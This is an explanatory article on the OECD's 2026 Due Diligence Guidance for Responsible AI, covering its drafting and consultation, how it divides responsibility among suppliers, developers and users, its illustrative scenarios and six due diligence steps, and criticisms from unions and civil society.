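# The OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI: drafting, consultation and content

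## How the OECD came to write the guidance, and who was consulted

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. It is a voluntary, government-backed text on how companies should find, prevent and remedy harm connected with artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD says it is meant to give companies practical help in applying two older OECD standards when they develop or use AI: a general code of conduct for multinational companies and a set of principles for AI. The guidance takes its central six-step procedure from the code of conduct and its idea of a trustworthy AI system from the AI principles. It is meant for suppliers of inputs such as data and computing power, companies that build or run AI systems, and companies in any sector that use them.

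The OECD is a forum where 38 member governments compare policies and agree on common standards. Its Council adopts the formal instruments. Specialised committees sit below the Council, and under them working parties of government officials do much of the detailed negotiation. Two of these working parties jointly oversaw the AI project.

### The standards behind the guidance

The code of conduct is the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct, or MNE Guidelines. "Responsible business conduct" (RBC) is the OECD's term for what governments expect of companies on human rights, labour, the environment and related matters. Governments first adopted the MNE Guidelines in 1976 and last updated them in June 2023. The current text, OECD (2023), has eleven chapters, including ones on employment, bribery, consumer protection, technology and tax.

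The MNE Guidelines mainly ask a company to carry out due diligence, the continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for harm it is involved in. The OECD calls such harm an "adverse impact", and calls harm that has not yet happened a "potential adverse impact", or "risk". Risk here means danger to people, the environment or society, rather than to the company's own profits. Due diligence also covers harm that suppliers, customers and other business partners cause.

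Every government that adheres to the MNE Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes them and handles complaints. The OECD explains in the introductory chapter of the AI guidance that any person or organisation may bring a case. The complainant goes to the NCP in a country where the company operates or is based, but the conduct may have taken place anywhere. The NCP then offers conciliation or mediation, publishes a final statement, and can add recommendations, but it is not a court. The 52 NCPs vary a good deal in quality, and OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, complains of a wide gap between the best of them and the many that have never handled a complaint.

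The guidance also builds on the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments, and the guidance calls all ten the AI Principles. The five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The Council changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, and revised the text more broadly in May 2024.

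### A voluntary text with some legal consequences

No company has a legal duty to follow the guidance. The MNE Guidelines state that they are "voluntary and not legally enforceable". An OECD Recommendation such as the AI Principles does not legally bind governments either, although it carries a political commitment and governments are expected to do their best to implement it. The guidance explains how to apply these two standards and cannot be more binding than they are.

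Under the MNE Guidelines, a company's first obligation is to obey domestic law. Where that law conflicts with the Guidelines, the company should follow the Guidelines as far as it can without breaking the law. Companies are expected to meet the standards even if a government fails to uphold them. For example, a company that sells AI in a country with weak privacy law would not satisfy the Guidelines just by obeying the law.

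Legislators also borrow from the OECD. In a review of its general due diligence guidance, the OECD (2024) found that more than half of the 52 adhering governments had introduced regulation that refers to or draws on it. Some of these laws require companies to publish information about their due diligence, while others require the due diligence itself or ban products associated with certain harms. The OECD says the AI guidance may help in understanding such laws, but warns against relying on it "as a blueprint for compliance".

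Differences in vocabulary alone justify the warning. In the AI Principles, deploying a system means roughly making it available for use, but in the European Union's AI Act a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, which is closer to what the guidance calls a user. A company that assumed the word meant the same in both texts could look up the wrong duties.

The guidance is voluntary, but NCPs give it a little added weight. The OECD expects them to find it useful in promoting the MNE Guidelines and in deciding cases about alleged breaches. A complainant could therefore ask why a company had not taken a step set out in the guidance. The NCP itself could do no more than publish a statement and recommendations, though these may still matter to the company's investors and customers.

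The AI guidance has less formal backing in one respect than the OECD's general due diligence guidance. After committee approval of the general guidance in 2018, the OECD Council adopted a Recommendation calling on governments to promote it and to support and monitor companies' use of it. The Council also asked for a progress report within five years. The front matter of the AI guidance records approval by two committees but no act of the Council.

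### Why two working parties shared the project

The Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct (WPRBC), which reports to the OECD's Investment Committee, contributed the due diligence method. At its meeting in October 2015, several governments, together with business, union and civil society representatives, backed the idea of general due diligence guidance for all sectors. Two years of work with these groups followed. The WPRBC approved the result, the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, in March 2018, and the Investment Committee approved it in April. The OECD already had more specialised guides for minerals, extractive industries, farming, and clothing and footwear, but none for digital technology.

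The 2023 update of the MNE Guidelines made that gap harder to ignore. The chapter on science, technology and innovation changed more than any other, according to the OECD's *Recoding our understanding of responsible business conduct* (2023). It now recommends that companies carry out due diligence on technology-related harm, and it covers developing, financing, selling, licensing, trading and using technology. But none of its seven recommendations singles out AI. A bank would have learned from the chapter that it should carry out due diligence on a credit-scoring model, but very little about how to do it.

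The Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which the Digital Policy Committee created in 2022, contributed the AI Principles and the formal mandate to the project. (Older OECD documents use the same abbreviation for an informal group of experts that helped prepare the AI Principles in 2018 and 2019.) In the foreword to the guidance, the OECD traces the project to May 2024, when ministers told the Digital Policy Committee, acting through AIGO, to develop further practical guidance on the AI Principles.

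That instruction was not as new as the foreword suggests. The earlier version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) already instructed the committee to develop practical guidance and to report on progress by the end of 2019. In 2024 ministers renewed the instruction, named AIGO to carry it out, and added that the guidance should meet "evolving developments and new policy priorities". Neither version of the instruction mentions due diligence, and AIGO could have fulfilled it with a technical manual or advice to regulators.

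Another change in the 2024 revision points more directly to a joint project with WPRBC. Under the 2019 text, those who build and run AI systems should manage risk systematically at each phase of a system's life. The revised text adds, under the principle of accountability, that they should also "adopt responsible business conduct" and co-operate where appropriate with suppliers, users and others. This addition brought the subject of the MNE Guidelines into the AI Principles, one year after the Guidelines' own chapter on technology was strengthened.

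The division of labour makes sense in theory. The AI Principles describe how a trustworthy system should behave, but not how a company can achieve this. The due diligence method provides a procedure, but it was built for any sector and doesn't describe what can go wrong in an AI system. The guidance combines them by treating the AI Principles as outcomes. A company checks its systems against the principles to find risks, then uses the due diligence steps to decide what to do. Joint oversight also meant that two committees had to approve the text, each with its own officials and outside advisers.

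### Drafting, 2023 to 2026

On 23 February 2023, before the ministerial mandate, the OECD published *Advancing accountability in AI*, a report on how to fit existing risk management methods to the phases of an AI system's life cycle. The guidance's idea of sorting companies by the activity they perform comes from this report.

A second paper developed the sorting further by mapping the relevant actors, issues and terms for responsible business conduct in AI. Both working parties discussed it in draft, but the date is uncertain. In note 4 of the guidance, the OECD places the discussion at meetings in November 2022, yet the draft has a 2023 document number, and the OECD also describes the draft there as a follow-up to the report of February 2023. The OECD most likely meant November 2023. WPRBC met on 7 and 8 November that year, according to the OECD's review of the 2018 guidance, which mentions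 the meeting in connection with other business. On either date, the two working parties had a joint paper at least half a year before ministers gave the instruction cited in the foreword, so the mandate looks more like authority for work already under way than the start of it.

Much of the substance came from the OECD.AI Expert Group on Risk & Accountability, which sits outside the formal committee structure and belongs to a wider network of specialists who advise the OECD on AI. According to the foreword, the guidance is based on this group's work, and the group has more than 100 members from government, civil society, workers' organisations, and large and small companies along the AI supply chain. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability* page lists three experts: Nozha Boujemaa of IKEA, Sebastian Hallensleben of the German engineering association VDE, and Andrea Renda of the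 Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels.

The same page contains a work plan in five steps, and the plan explains a good deal about the form of the finished text:

1. Map the main standards and frameworks for AI risk, from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the EU, onto one common outline.
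2. Compare their concepts and terms, and look for gaps.
3. Turn the analysis into good practice on due diligence for responsible business conduct in AI.
4. Study how far certification schemes agree with OECD standards.
5. Build an online tool that lets organisations compare the frameworks.

Due diligence is only the third step in the group's work, after a large comparison of rules written by others. The group was initially concerned that a growing number of incompatible frameworks would make trustworthy AI more complicated and costly to put into practice. The published guidance reflects that concern. Each of its six steps opens with a table of related provisions in existing frameworks, and one of its stated objectives is to help companies navigate those frameworks. A later version of the group's page, the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, puts more emphasis on accountability for harm and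 describes the guidance as still in development.

By the autumn of 2025 a draft had reached the stage of negotiated edits, and WPRBC discussed it at its meeting of 29 and 30 October. The Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee approved and declassified the guidance on 26 January 2026, according to the front matter of the full text, OECD (2026). The OECD (2026) Korean edition has the same date. If the joint discussion of the actor mapping did take place in November 2023, the work from then to approval took a little over two years, about as long as developing the 2018 guidance.

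The OECD published the guidance on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It released the text at the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on AI policy, according to the Australian NCP (AusNCP) in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). In its launch post, the OECD called the text the first internationally agreed, government-backed guidance of its kind and said it had the support of all member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU. The online tool that the expert group had planned was not yet available. AusNCP said it would launch in the week of 29 June to 3 July 2026, to coincide with the fiftieth anniversary of the MNE Guidelines.

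### The consultation record

Besides the members of the expert group, four organisations had a recognised role in the consultation. The OECD writes in the foreword that the guidance "benefitted significantly" from their review and feedback. Business at OECD (BIAC) represents employers and industry, and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents unions. Civil society had two representatives because oversight of the guidance was split between two policy areas. OECD Watch formally represents it in the OECD's work on responsible business conduct, and the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) does so in digital policy.

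The OECD does not say in the foreword what any of the four asked for, or which requests it accepted. The organisations' own statements give a little more detail. TUAC writes in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that it supported the project from the outset, and that unions expected concrete actions on the risks that AI poses to workers, with clear examples. OECD Watch writes in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that it spent two years after the 2023 update advocating alongside unions and other civil society groups for the strongest possible text. Such long and organised involvement makes it hard to argue that the OECD wrote the guidance behind closed doors with industry.

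There is no trace of an open call for public comments on the guidance, and no public copy of any draft. The OECD mentions neither in the foreword, where a public consultation would normally appear. A brief call may have left no record, but on the available evidence, a small AI company or a group of data workers that belonged to none of the recognised bodies had no direct way to comment. Without a public draft, outsiders also cannot compare versions to see which passages governments added, softened or removed.

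Even the recognised bodies were unhappy with how WPRBC consulted them. In July 2025, while the AI guidance was in preparation, three of them, Business at OECD, TUAC and OECD Watch, published a *Joint statement* (2025). They wrote that short consultation periods, occasionally over or near holidays, had limited their ability to comment meaningfully. They asked to normally have four weeks to comment in writing on drafts, and to receive draft agendas at least six weeks before a meeting. They also wanted to take part in almost all items at WPRBC meetings, with government-only sessions as the exception, and to have a say in setting the working party's agenda.

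Employers, unions and campaigners want different things from the OECD, so a shared complaint about procedure deserves some credence. It is weaker evidence about the AI guidance in particular, because the statement concerns WPRBC's work in general and does not mention AI. The three organisations do not say which drafts they had too little time for, so it is unknown whether the AI text was among them.

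OECD Watch did have access to at least one discussion of the draft. In *Reporting back from a busy week at the OECD!*, it reports that Marian Ingrams, of its secretariat, raised concerns about proposed changes to the AI guidance at the WPRBC meeting in October 2025. OECD Watch gives her objection one sentence, without describing the changes or saying who had proposed them. It gives much more detail about its position on another draft discussed at the meeting, a set of principles on a fair transition to a low-carbon economy. It wanted to keep the term "just transition" and strengthen the language on phasing out fossil fuels and on Indigenous peoples' rights.

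Nothing on the public record shows that the October edits removed material on the particular risks of AI. OECD Watch and TUAC both criticised the published guidance for failing to set out those risks, but neither organisation's statement on the final text connects this criticism to the October meeting. The disputed changes may have concerned something else, and governments may have dropped some of them before January.

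## Which companies are covered and how responsibility is divided

The OECD addresses the guidance to multinational companies, but this narrows the field less than it seems to. The MNE Guidelines contain no precise definition of a multinational, and what matters is mainly whether a company's structure or activities are international. A ten-person company that sells an app abroad could qualify. The OECD then sorts companies by what they do:

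- Group 1, the suppliers, provide what others need to build AI. This includes data, data annotation (labelling images or text so that a model can learn from them), code, evaluation methods, computing power, hardware and capital. App stores and digital labour platforms also belong here.
- Group 2, the developers and operators, design, build, adapt, test, deploy, run or monitor AI systems.
- Group 3, the users, rely on AI in their own operations, products or services. They may be banks, manufacturers or shops with no other connection to the technology sector.

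The groups overlap. A cloud company that rents out computing power, trains its own model and uses the model to screen job applicants would belong to all three and should adapt its due diligence to each activity. A company that modifies an existing model for its own business and deploys it again may count as both a developer and a user.

A company can deploy a system through any distribution channel. The OECD expressly includes open-source distribution, so a company that offers its model as a free download has the same role as one that sells access. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is only a user under the guidance, although it would be a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act.

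The OECD acknowledges that most of the practical examples concern Group 2. The imbalance is especially large in the part on harm that a company causes or contributes to, which has 24 numbered examples for developers and operators, two for users and none specifically for suppliers. Six more apply to everyone. Elsewhere, the examples for suppliers are about the AI companies they supply. A data-labelling company would find advice on asking about its customers' systems but little on how to treat its own staff, although the OECD still expects it to deal with harm in its own operations.

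Companies that use AI have more freedom to give its risks a low priority. They should consider these risks alongside the others in their business, so a clothing company whose chatbot poses little danger may reasonably focus on factory safety instead.

Companies of every size should carry out due diligence, but the OECD accepts that small ones may struggle to consult affected people, influence larger partners and pay for preventive measures. How much a company should do depends on its size, its involvement in the harm and the harm's severity, so a start-up whose product could seriously injure people can't use its size as a reason to do little. The OECD encourages small companies to pool resources through industry schemes, and large ones to prioritise helping their smaller partners. It also describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement" rather than perfection, and warns companies against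 shifting their own responsibility to others.

### Cause, contribute or directly linked

Many other AI risk frameworks concentrate on a company's own operations and products. The OECD says its approach differs mainly by explicitly including business relationships. Holding a company as responsible for a supplier's conduct as for its own would be unworkable, so the guidance distinguishes three degrees of involvement. These determine when a company should provide a remedy and when it need only use "leverage", its ability to change a business partner's conduct.

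| Involvement | When it applies | What the OECD expects |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred |
| Contribute | The company produces the harm together with others, or causes, facilitates or incentivises another's harmful conduct | Stop or prevent its contribution, remedy its share, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk |
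| Directly linked | A business partner causes harm connected to the company's operations, products or services | Use leverage to make the partner prevent, reduce or remedy the harm |

The line between contributing to harm and being directly linked to it is likely to cause the most argument, because a company that contributed should help to repair the damage. A contribution has to be substantial, which the AI guidance explains only by excluding minor or trivial ones. The OECD's general guidance of 2018 is more helpful because it lists factors to consider, including how far the company encouraged the harm or raised the risk, whether it could or should have known, and whether it did anything to reduce the danger. A business relationship with whoever caused the harm is not necessarily a contribution.

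In one example from the 2018 guidance, a retailer sets a delivery deadline it knows to be unworkable and restricts subcontracting, so the manufacturer's employees work excessive overtime. Although the retailer did not set their hours, it may be contributing to the harm if it took no steps to reduce the risk.

Direct linkage doesn't require a contract. The OECD gives the example of a company whose products contain cobalt mined by children. The company is directly linked to the child labour even if a smelter and a trader stand between it and the mine. These categories do not override domestic rules on legal liability.

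### Three invented companies

The guidance illustrates the test with short scenarios. In one, Company V develops and deploys a generative model trained on data scraped from public sources and on its subscribers' private information, including what they type into prompts. V has no effective means of informing them of this use, and the model leaks private data in its outputs. The OECD concludes that V is causing the harm to privacy. Someone has to enter a prompt for the data to leak, but V chose the data, trained the model and omitted the safeguards. The OECD does not say whether it would have reached the same conclusion based on the scraping alone.

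Company X sells a surveillance system that analyses workers' emails, messages, computer use and camera footage. It can flag fatigue, aggression or frequent negative remarks about the employer. Company A, which was reportedly fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, buys the system for a warehouse. Company A uses the results in deciding to dismiss employees it believes are organising a union. The OECD finds that X is contributing to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to cause harm, X had not built in sufficient safeguards, and A's record made the outcome more likely.

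In a variation, X gives an academic institution access to the same system for a study of worker productivity. The institution also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD says X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the reported purpose was not likely to cause harm and the customer was not foreseeably high-risk.

The product is the same in both cases and lacks the same safeguards; only the customer's record and stated purpose differ. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's first reason for finding that X contributed to the harm in the warehouse case, which was the system's design. If bad design were enough, X would also have contributed to the harm at the academic institution. The two answers are most consistent if a contribution requires both a poorly safeguarded product and a foreseeably risky sale, but the OECD never states such a rule.

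The 2018 test counts what a company should have known, which discourages sellers from asking their customers as few questions as possible. The AI guidance also suggests flagging high-risk sales for further checks before approval. X still has responsibilities after it has made a reasonable sale. The OECD doesn't classify X's involvement in the academic case, but X is most plausibly directly linked to the monitoring through its product, and should use its leverage once it learns of the monitoring.

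The same reasoning would apply to sales to governments. OECD Watch criticises the OECD for not drawing attention to governments as users of AI, and to repressive regimes as potential misusers. Because the Guidance is addressed to companies, it gives a police force no duties, but it does give duties to a company that sells the police a surveillance system. If the police force had a history of persecuting dissidents, that history would be at least as clear a warning to the seller as Company A's fine.

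In the last scenario, Company Y is developing a system to detect a form of skin cancer and buys its training images from Company B. B's workers review and label thousands of images, some graphic, and many report harm to their mental health. B offers them no psychological support and has no system for engaging with them. Local law gives them little protection. The OECD treats B as the cause of the harm and Y as directly linked to it. Y should press B to improve conditions and to provide a remedy, but Y need not compensate the workers itself.

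If Y keeps buying from B without trying to reduce the risk, its link to the harm may become a contribution over time. The OECD doesn't say how long this takes or how much effort would prevent it. By analogy with the retailer, a developer could also be contributing from the start through its own purchasing, if it knowingly set a supplier impossible deadlines for labelling distressing images.

These scenarios weaken part of the union criticism of the guidance. TUAC objects that the OECD fails to acknowledge labour rights violations in the AI value chain and the use of AI to undermine freedom of association, but Companies Y and X illustrate these problems. However, the scenarios only show how to classify a company's involvement, and unions had wanted concrete recommendations.

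### Leverage, and partners too important to leave

Y can put pressure on B by raising the problem with senior managers, writing expectations into the contract, offering longer-term orders in return for improvement, or warning that it may leave. It can also approach regulators or, where competition law allows, act with other companies. A seller such as X has less influence after the sale, but the OECD suggests restricting services the system depends on, such as updates, customer support or servers.

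This only works if the seller still has something to withhold. A developer that has let people download a model and run it on their own computers has given up much of its leverage. The OECD notes that even licence terms may be hard to enforce for fully downloadable or open systems.

A company that supplies general-purpose AI may have thousands of business relationships, too many to examine one by one. The OECD therefore recommends paying particular attention to "control points", the relatively few companies on which many others depend. It names semiconductor manufacturers, very large online platforms and foundation models, which other companies use to build their products. If a control point carries out proper due diligence, its customers have "some comfort" that it has dealt with the risks, and need not examine every other company in detail.

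The idea of control points comes from the 2018 guidance and is easiest to understand with physical goods. A smelter may process metal from many mines, so one good audit of the smelter can reveal a lot about conditions further up the chain. A foundation model developer may know where its training data came from, but it often knows much less about what happens after other companies build products on the model. The OECD also assumes that control points are usually already subject to audits, public reporting or regulation. Its examples of such rules are all from the EU, so they offer less assurance to customers elsewhere.

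Because there are so few of these companies, checking them is efficient, but ending a relationship with one is hard. The MNE Guidelines treat ending a relationship, or disengagement, as a last resort. A company may consider it after attempts at mitigation have failed, where mitigation isn't feasible, or where the harm is very severe. It should also consider the damage its departure would do. For AI, the OECD admits that disengagement may be impossible, because only a handful of companies supply general-purpose models or semiconductors.

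A customer in that position should report the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider its decision if circumstances change. The OECD adds that the customer may benefit from explaining publicly why it stayed and how it is applying leverage. These precautions are sensible, but a hospital that depends on one model developer could take them all and see no change in the developer's conduct. Joint pressure from many customers has a better chance of changing it, although the OECD says more research is needed on disengagement in AI.

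### Investors

Investors count as suppliers because they provide capital, and they may be able to influence companies that customers cannot. The OECD considers early-stage investors especially well placed to do this because they help shape a project. It suggests that investors question companies about their due diligence, file shareholder resolutions and, if other methods fail, consider voting against directors or selling their stakes. Investors can also become responsible for harm themselves. In a 2018 example, the OECD describes a private equity investor who sits on the board of a steel plant and votes against equipment to treat polluted run-off. The investor may then be contributing to the contamination of local drinking water.

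Some evidence suggests that investor pressure has an effect. Since 2022, an investor group called the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has led outreach to 44 companies that had no public AI principles. The OECD reports that these efforts helped push 14 more companies to announce principles in 2023, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in a benchmark. However, publishing principles doesn't show that a company treats anyone better.

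*Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* (Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI attracted 61% of all venture capital in 2025. Yet investors have trouble distinguishing companies that manage AI risks well from those that merely make promises, and they have no common set of indicators for doing so.

### The mines and factories behind the hardware

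The guidance treats chip makers as Group 1 suppliers but excludes hardware supply chains, including the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of components. It leaves these to separate OECD guidance, although the OECD's launch post advertised a "whole-of-value-chain" approach.

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation that works across Southeast Asia, strongly objects to this exclusion. *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the foundation's digital rights adviser, Linis-Dinco (2026), argues that the exclusion leaves out the places where harm is worst. The statement cites cobalt miners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people who sort discarded electronics, and data labellers who earn one to three dollars an hour.

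The objection is mistaken about data labellers, because annotation companies belong to Group 1 and Company Y's scenario is about their workers. Linis-Dinco has a stronger point about the outsourcing companies that stand between large AI developers and these workers and take the blame for poor conditions. Under the involvement test, a developer that uses such an intermediary is still connected to the harm, but often only through direct linkage. The developer can then meet the OECD's expectations by using its leverage, while the duty to provide a remedy stays with a subcontractor that may have little money.

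Excluding mining from the guidance avoids duplication without releasing anyone from responsibility. Note 5 refers companies to the OECD's existing guidance on minerals, and the OECD's 2018 cobalt example shows that its general standard already applies to buyers far from the mine.

The answer is less convincing for manufacturing. Note 5 cites the OECD's *Due diligence in electronics and vehicle manufacturing*, a 2025 case study that covers final assembly and the making of components, including semiconductors. It describes serious risks, including forced labour and exposure to hazardous chemicals, but its example is a fictional car manufacturer, and it does not give detailed guidance for companies that buy AI hardware. Interviewees said that companies' systems focused mainly on minerals and immediate suppliers, and that few joint initiatives looked further into manufacturing. The OECD also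 found that large brands often have limited power over the makers of parts they need, a difficulty AI companies also face with advanced chips.

Neither text seems to address electronic waste clearly. The 2025 case study divides the supply chain into four phases, from raw materials to final assembly, so it leaves out disposal. The AI guidance recommends decommissioning AI systems safely, but none of its practical examples mentions what should happen to the discarded servers and chips.

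## The six steps, and the dispute over leaving out a list of risks

The OECD's six steps run from writing a policy to repairing damage, because a company must look for a harm before it can work out its share of responsibility for it. Although the steps are numbered, companies should work on all six at once and keep returning to them. The OECD gives practical examples for each step, but warns that they are not a complete checklist and do not suit every situation.

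A company that runs a companion chatbot is a useful test case. The OECD includes companionship and mental health advice, particularly for children and vulnerable people, among the potentially high-risk uses of AI, so the company has good reason to take due diligence seriously.

### Policy and risk assessment

Step 1 starts from the policies a company already has. The company commits to the MNE Guidelines and the AI Principles, sets out how it will carry out due diligence, and makes senior managers and the board responsible for it. It should also set its own thresholds for low, medium and high risk. The OECD suggests linking staff evaluations to goals such as energy consumption or consulting affected people. Without such incentives, a product team whose bonuses depend on growth has little reason to report a problem. By the end of the step, the company should have a policy it can publish and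 a record of who decides what.

In Step 2, a developer starts from a register of its AI systems and scans them for possible harm. It can draw on incident databases, court cases, union reports and past NCP cases. If it has too many systems to examine closely, it can screen every new one with a short questionnaire and investigate those that show signs of high risk. A company that merely uses AI may be able to stop there if its uses pose little danger.

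The chatbot company would have to go further. It should review test results and consult users, outside experts and people who may be affected, before and during the project. Where it can't reach those people directly, it can turn to unions, civil society groups or independent experts. It then assesses its involvement in each harm and decides which to deal with first. It should be able to explain that decision to outsiders.

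### Ranking one harm against another

The OECD ranks risks by severity and likelihood. Severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how far it reaches, for example how many people it affects) and irremediability (the extent to which people or the environment cannot be restored to their earlier state). The OECD gives no numerical formula and doesn't say how much weight each factor should carry.

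Two of the OECD's short examples involve chatbots. One recommends self-harm to an individual user, which illustrates irremediability. Another shares violent content, according to 20% of its users, which illustrates likelihood. The OECD does not compare the two, but if both problems occurred in the same product, the company's assessment might look like this:

| Factor | Self-harm advice to one user | Violent content reported by 20% of users |
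|---|---|---|
| Scale | Possible serious injury or death | Often distress, but potentially worse for vulnerable users |
| Scope | One known case | A fifth of users |
| Irremediability | Very high if the user acts on the advice | Usually lower |
| Likelihood | Hard to estimate from one case | High |

Suppose the chatbot has a million users, of whom ten (one in 100,000) receive advice to self-harm and 200,000 report violent content. Ranking the risks only by the number of people affected would put the violent content first. Giving enough weight to death would put the self-harm advice first, so the order depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

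The OECD leaves this choice to the company. When one risk is unlikely but very severe and another is likely but less severe, the company should show that it is considering and monitoring both and has a process for responding to the one it considers most significant at the time. Most people would probably want this company to deal with the self-harm advice first. The OECD also asks companies to consider how risks are linked, so the company should check whether the two problems share a cause, such as a weak content filter.

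Because of this flexibility, two companies with the same facts could justify opposite priorities, and a company could favour the problem that is cheaper to fix. The OECD guards against this mainly through openness. Companies should involve stakeholders in setting priorities, publish their criteria and reasons, and show progress against targets with deadlines. They should also move on to less significant harms once they have dealt with the worst.

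### Acting, tracking and reporting

Step 3 starts from the ranked list. The company should stop any activity that causes or contributes to harm, put senior staff in charge, and work out with affected people how to prevent a recurrence. The chatbot company might program a fixed, safe reply to messages about self-harm. If severe harm is already occurring, the company should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk.

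Some activities are hard to end quickly, for example when a government service depends on them. The company should draw up a roadmap for ending them, and may benefit from explaining the delay in public. It can also weigh a safeguard against the system's benefits and any new risks the safeguard creates. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all, for instance, might turn away someone looking for help. For harm caused by a supplier or customer, the OECD recommends a joint plan with clear deadlines and ways of measuring improvement.

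In step 4, the company checks whether these measures worked. It tracks the system's performance, asks affected people what has changed, and looks for risks it missed. It may also commission an audit or reassess a supplier. The chatbot company should be able to show that dangerous replies have become rarer, not just that it installed a filter.

Measuring results matters because paperwork can increase without helping anyone. Business at OECD's *Ten Lessons Learned from 50 Years of Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) cites a 2012 US rule that required companies to disclose the origins of certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and nearby countries. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence there.

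In Step 5, the company publishes its policies, the significant risks it found, how it ranked them, what it did about them, and the results. It should also tell affected people what is relevant to them in a form they can use. The chatbot company might publish an annual report for investors and researchers and a much shorter notice for users and parents.

This step has a large exception for business secrets. Under a note to the step, companies need not disclose information that may endanger their competitive position unless investors need it to make informed decisions and avoid being misled. The note has no similar provision for information that users or workers need. The OECD expects companies to make good-faith efforts to communicate despite confidentiality, but a company could find some support in this wording for hiding an embarrassing test result.

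### Remedy and the mapping tables

Step 6 applies when a company has caused or contributed to actual harm. It aims to put people back in the position they would have been in without the harm. In one of the OECD's examples of wide-reaching harm, biased recommendations from an AI system lead a government welfare service to cancel aid to thousands of families. A remedy might combine restoring the payments, compensating the families for debts they ran up in the meantime, apologising, and ending use of the system. If a chatbot user has died, no remedy can restore the earlier situation, which is why irremediability counts towards a harm's severity.

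People can seek a remedy through the company's own complaints procedure, a court, an ombudsperson or an NCP. The OECD also mentions audits of the algorithm by independent panels. The company should be able to show that people could complain and how it responded.

The OECD claims that its approach sometimes closes gaps in other frameworks, especially on remedy and stakeholder engagement. The mapping tables at the start of each step provide some evidence for this. They also show companies where work they already do under another framework may count. For example, a company that follows the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can see that the framework's "Govern" section relates to Step 1.

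The table for Step 1 lists 18 frameworks, but the table for Step 6 lists only seven. The Step 6 table omits the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and the Hiroshima Process code (a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI). Some of the seven matches also look weak. For example, the OECD cites an article on terms and conditions from the EU's Digital Services Act. The clearest matches are the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, neither of which is specifically about AI.

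This supports the OECD's claim that AI frameworks tend to neglect remedy, but it doesn't prove that the frameworks missing from the Step 6 table ignore it. The OECD says the tables do not establish equivalence, and a provision can be listed under another step. For example, HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, has a component called "Access to Remedies", but the OECD lists it under Step 3, so HUDERIA does not appear in the Step 6 table.

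The guidance also may not fill the gap well. Step 6 has only two numbered examples and a general list of remedies and ways to obtain them. A company learns that it should repair the harm, but not how to trace everyone a biased system turned down, or how to divide the cost between a developer and its customer.

### Why the OECD left out its own list of risks

The guidance contains no list of AI risks that every company should address. The OECD calls this a "risk-agnostic approach" and gives one reason for it: to "remain evergreen". Companies should identify their own priorities using other frameworks, and future research can supplement the text as understanding of AI changes.

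Leaving out a list of risks has some merit. A list written in 2023 might have paid little attention to AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and companies could treat any official list as complete. Governments may also have found it easier to agree on a procedure than on a list of harms, although the OECD doesn't say so. Even without a list, companies are not free to ignore whole subjects, because the MNE Guidelines already cover human rights, employment, the environment and consumer protection.

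The wish to keep the text current is a better argument against a closed list than against having a list at all. The OECD could have published an open list and updated it separately. The guidance already includes eight kinds of high-risk use taken from other frameworks, including screening job applicants, predictive policing and uses that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. These examples can go out of date too. They describe where AI is used, but give little information about what might go wrong or what a company should do about it.

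The OECD does name specific harms in its launch post, including low pay and psychological distress among data workers, the water and energy consumption of data centres, leaks of personal data, and deepfakes. It also says the standards behind the guidance offer "comprehensive coverage of all risk areas". That may be true of the procedure, which a company can apply to any harm, but a small company with no specialist staff would still have to work out which harms to look for.

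### How well the criticisms fit the text

TUAC wanted concrete recommendations on particular risks so that unions could compare a company's practice with OECD standards and press it to close the gaps. TUAC says that without them the guidance is "little more than a collection of broadly available information". This is partly fair, since the OECD itself says that the practical examples draw on existing frameworks, desk research and consultations with experts. But the guidance also applies the involvement test to AI, which gives unions an argument about who should pay for a remedy.

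TUAC overstates its case when it says the guidance makes no reference to the risks AI poses to workers. The guidance's example of Company X's surveillance system is one such reference, and Step 2 also mentions labour risks in data annotation and content moderation.

The arguments over stakeholder engagement are more evenly balanced. The OECD says engagement should be two-way, in good faith and responsive to people's views, and that people should have a chance to comment before major decisions that may affect them. TUAC objects that this amounts to informing and consulting people, with no mention of stakeholders monitoring risks or helping to decide how to reduce them.

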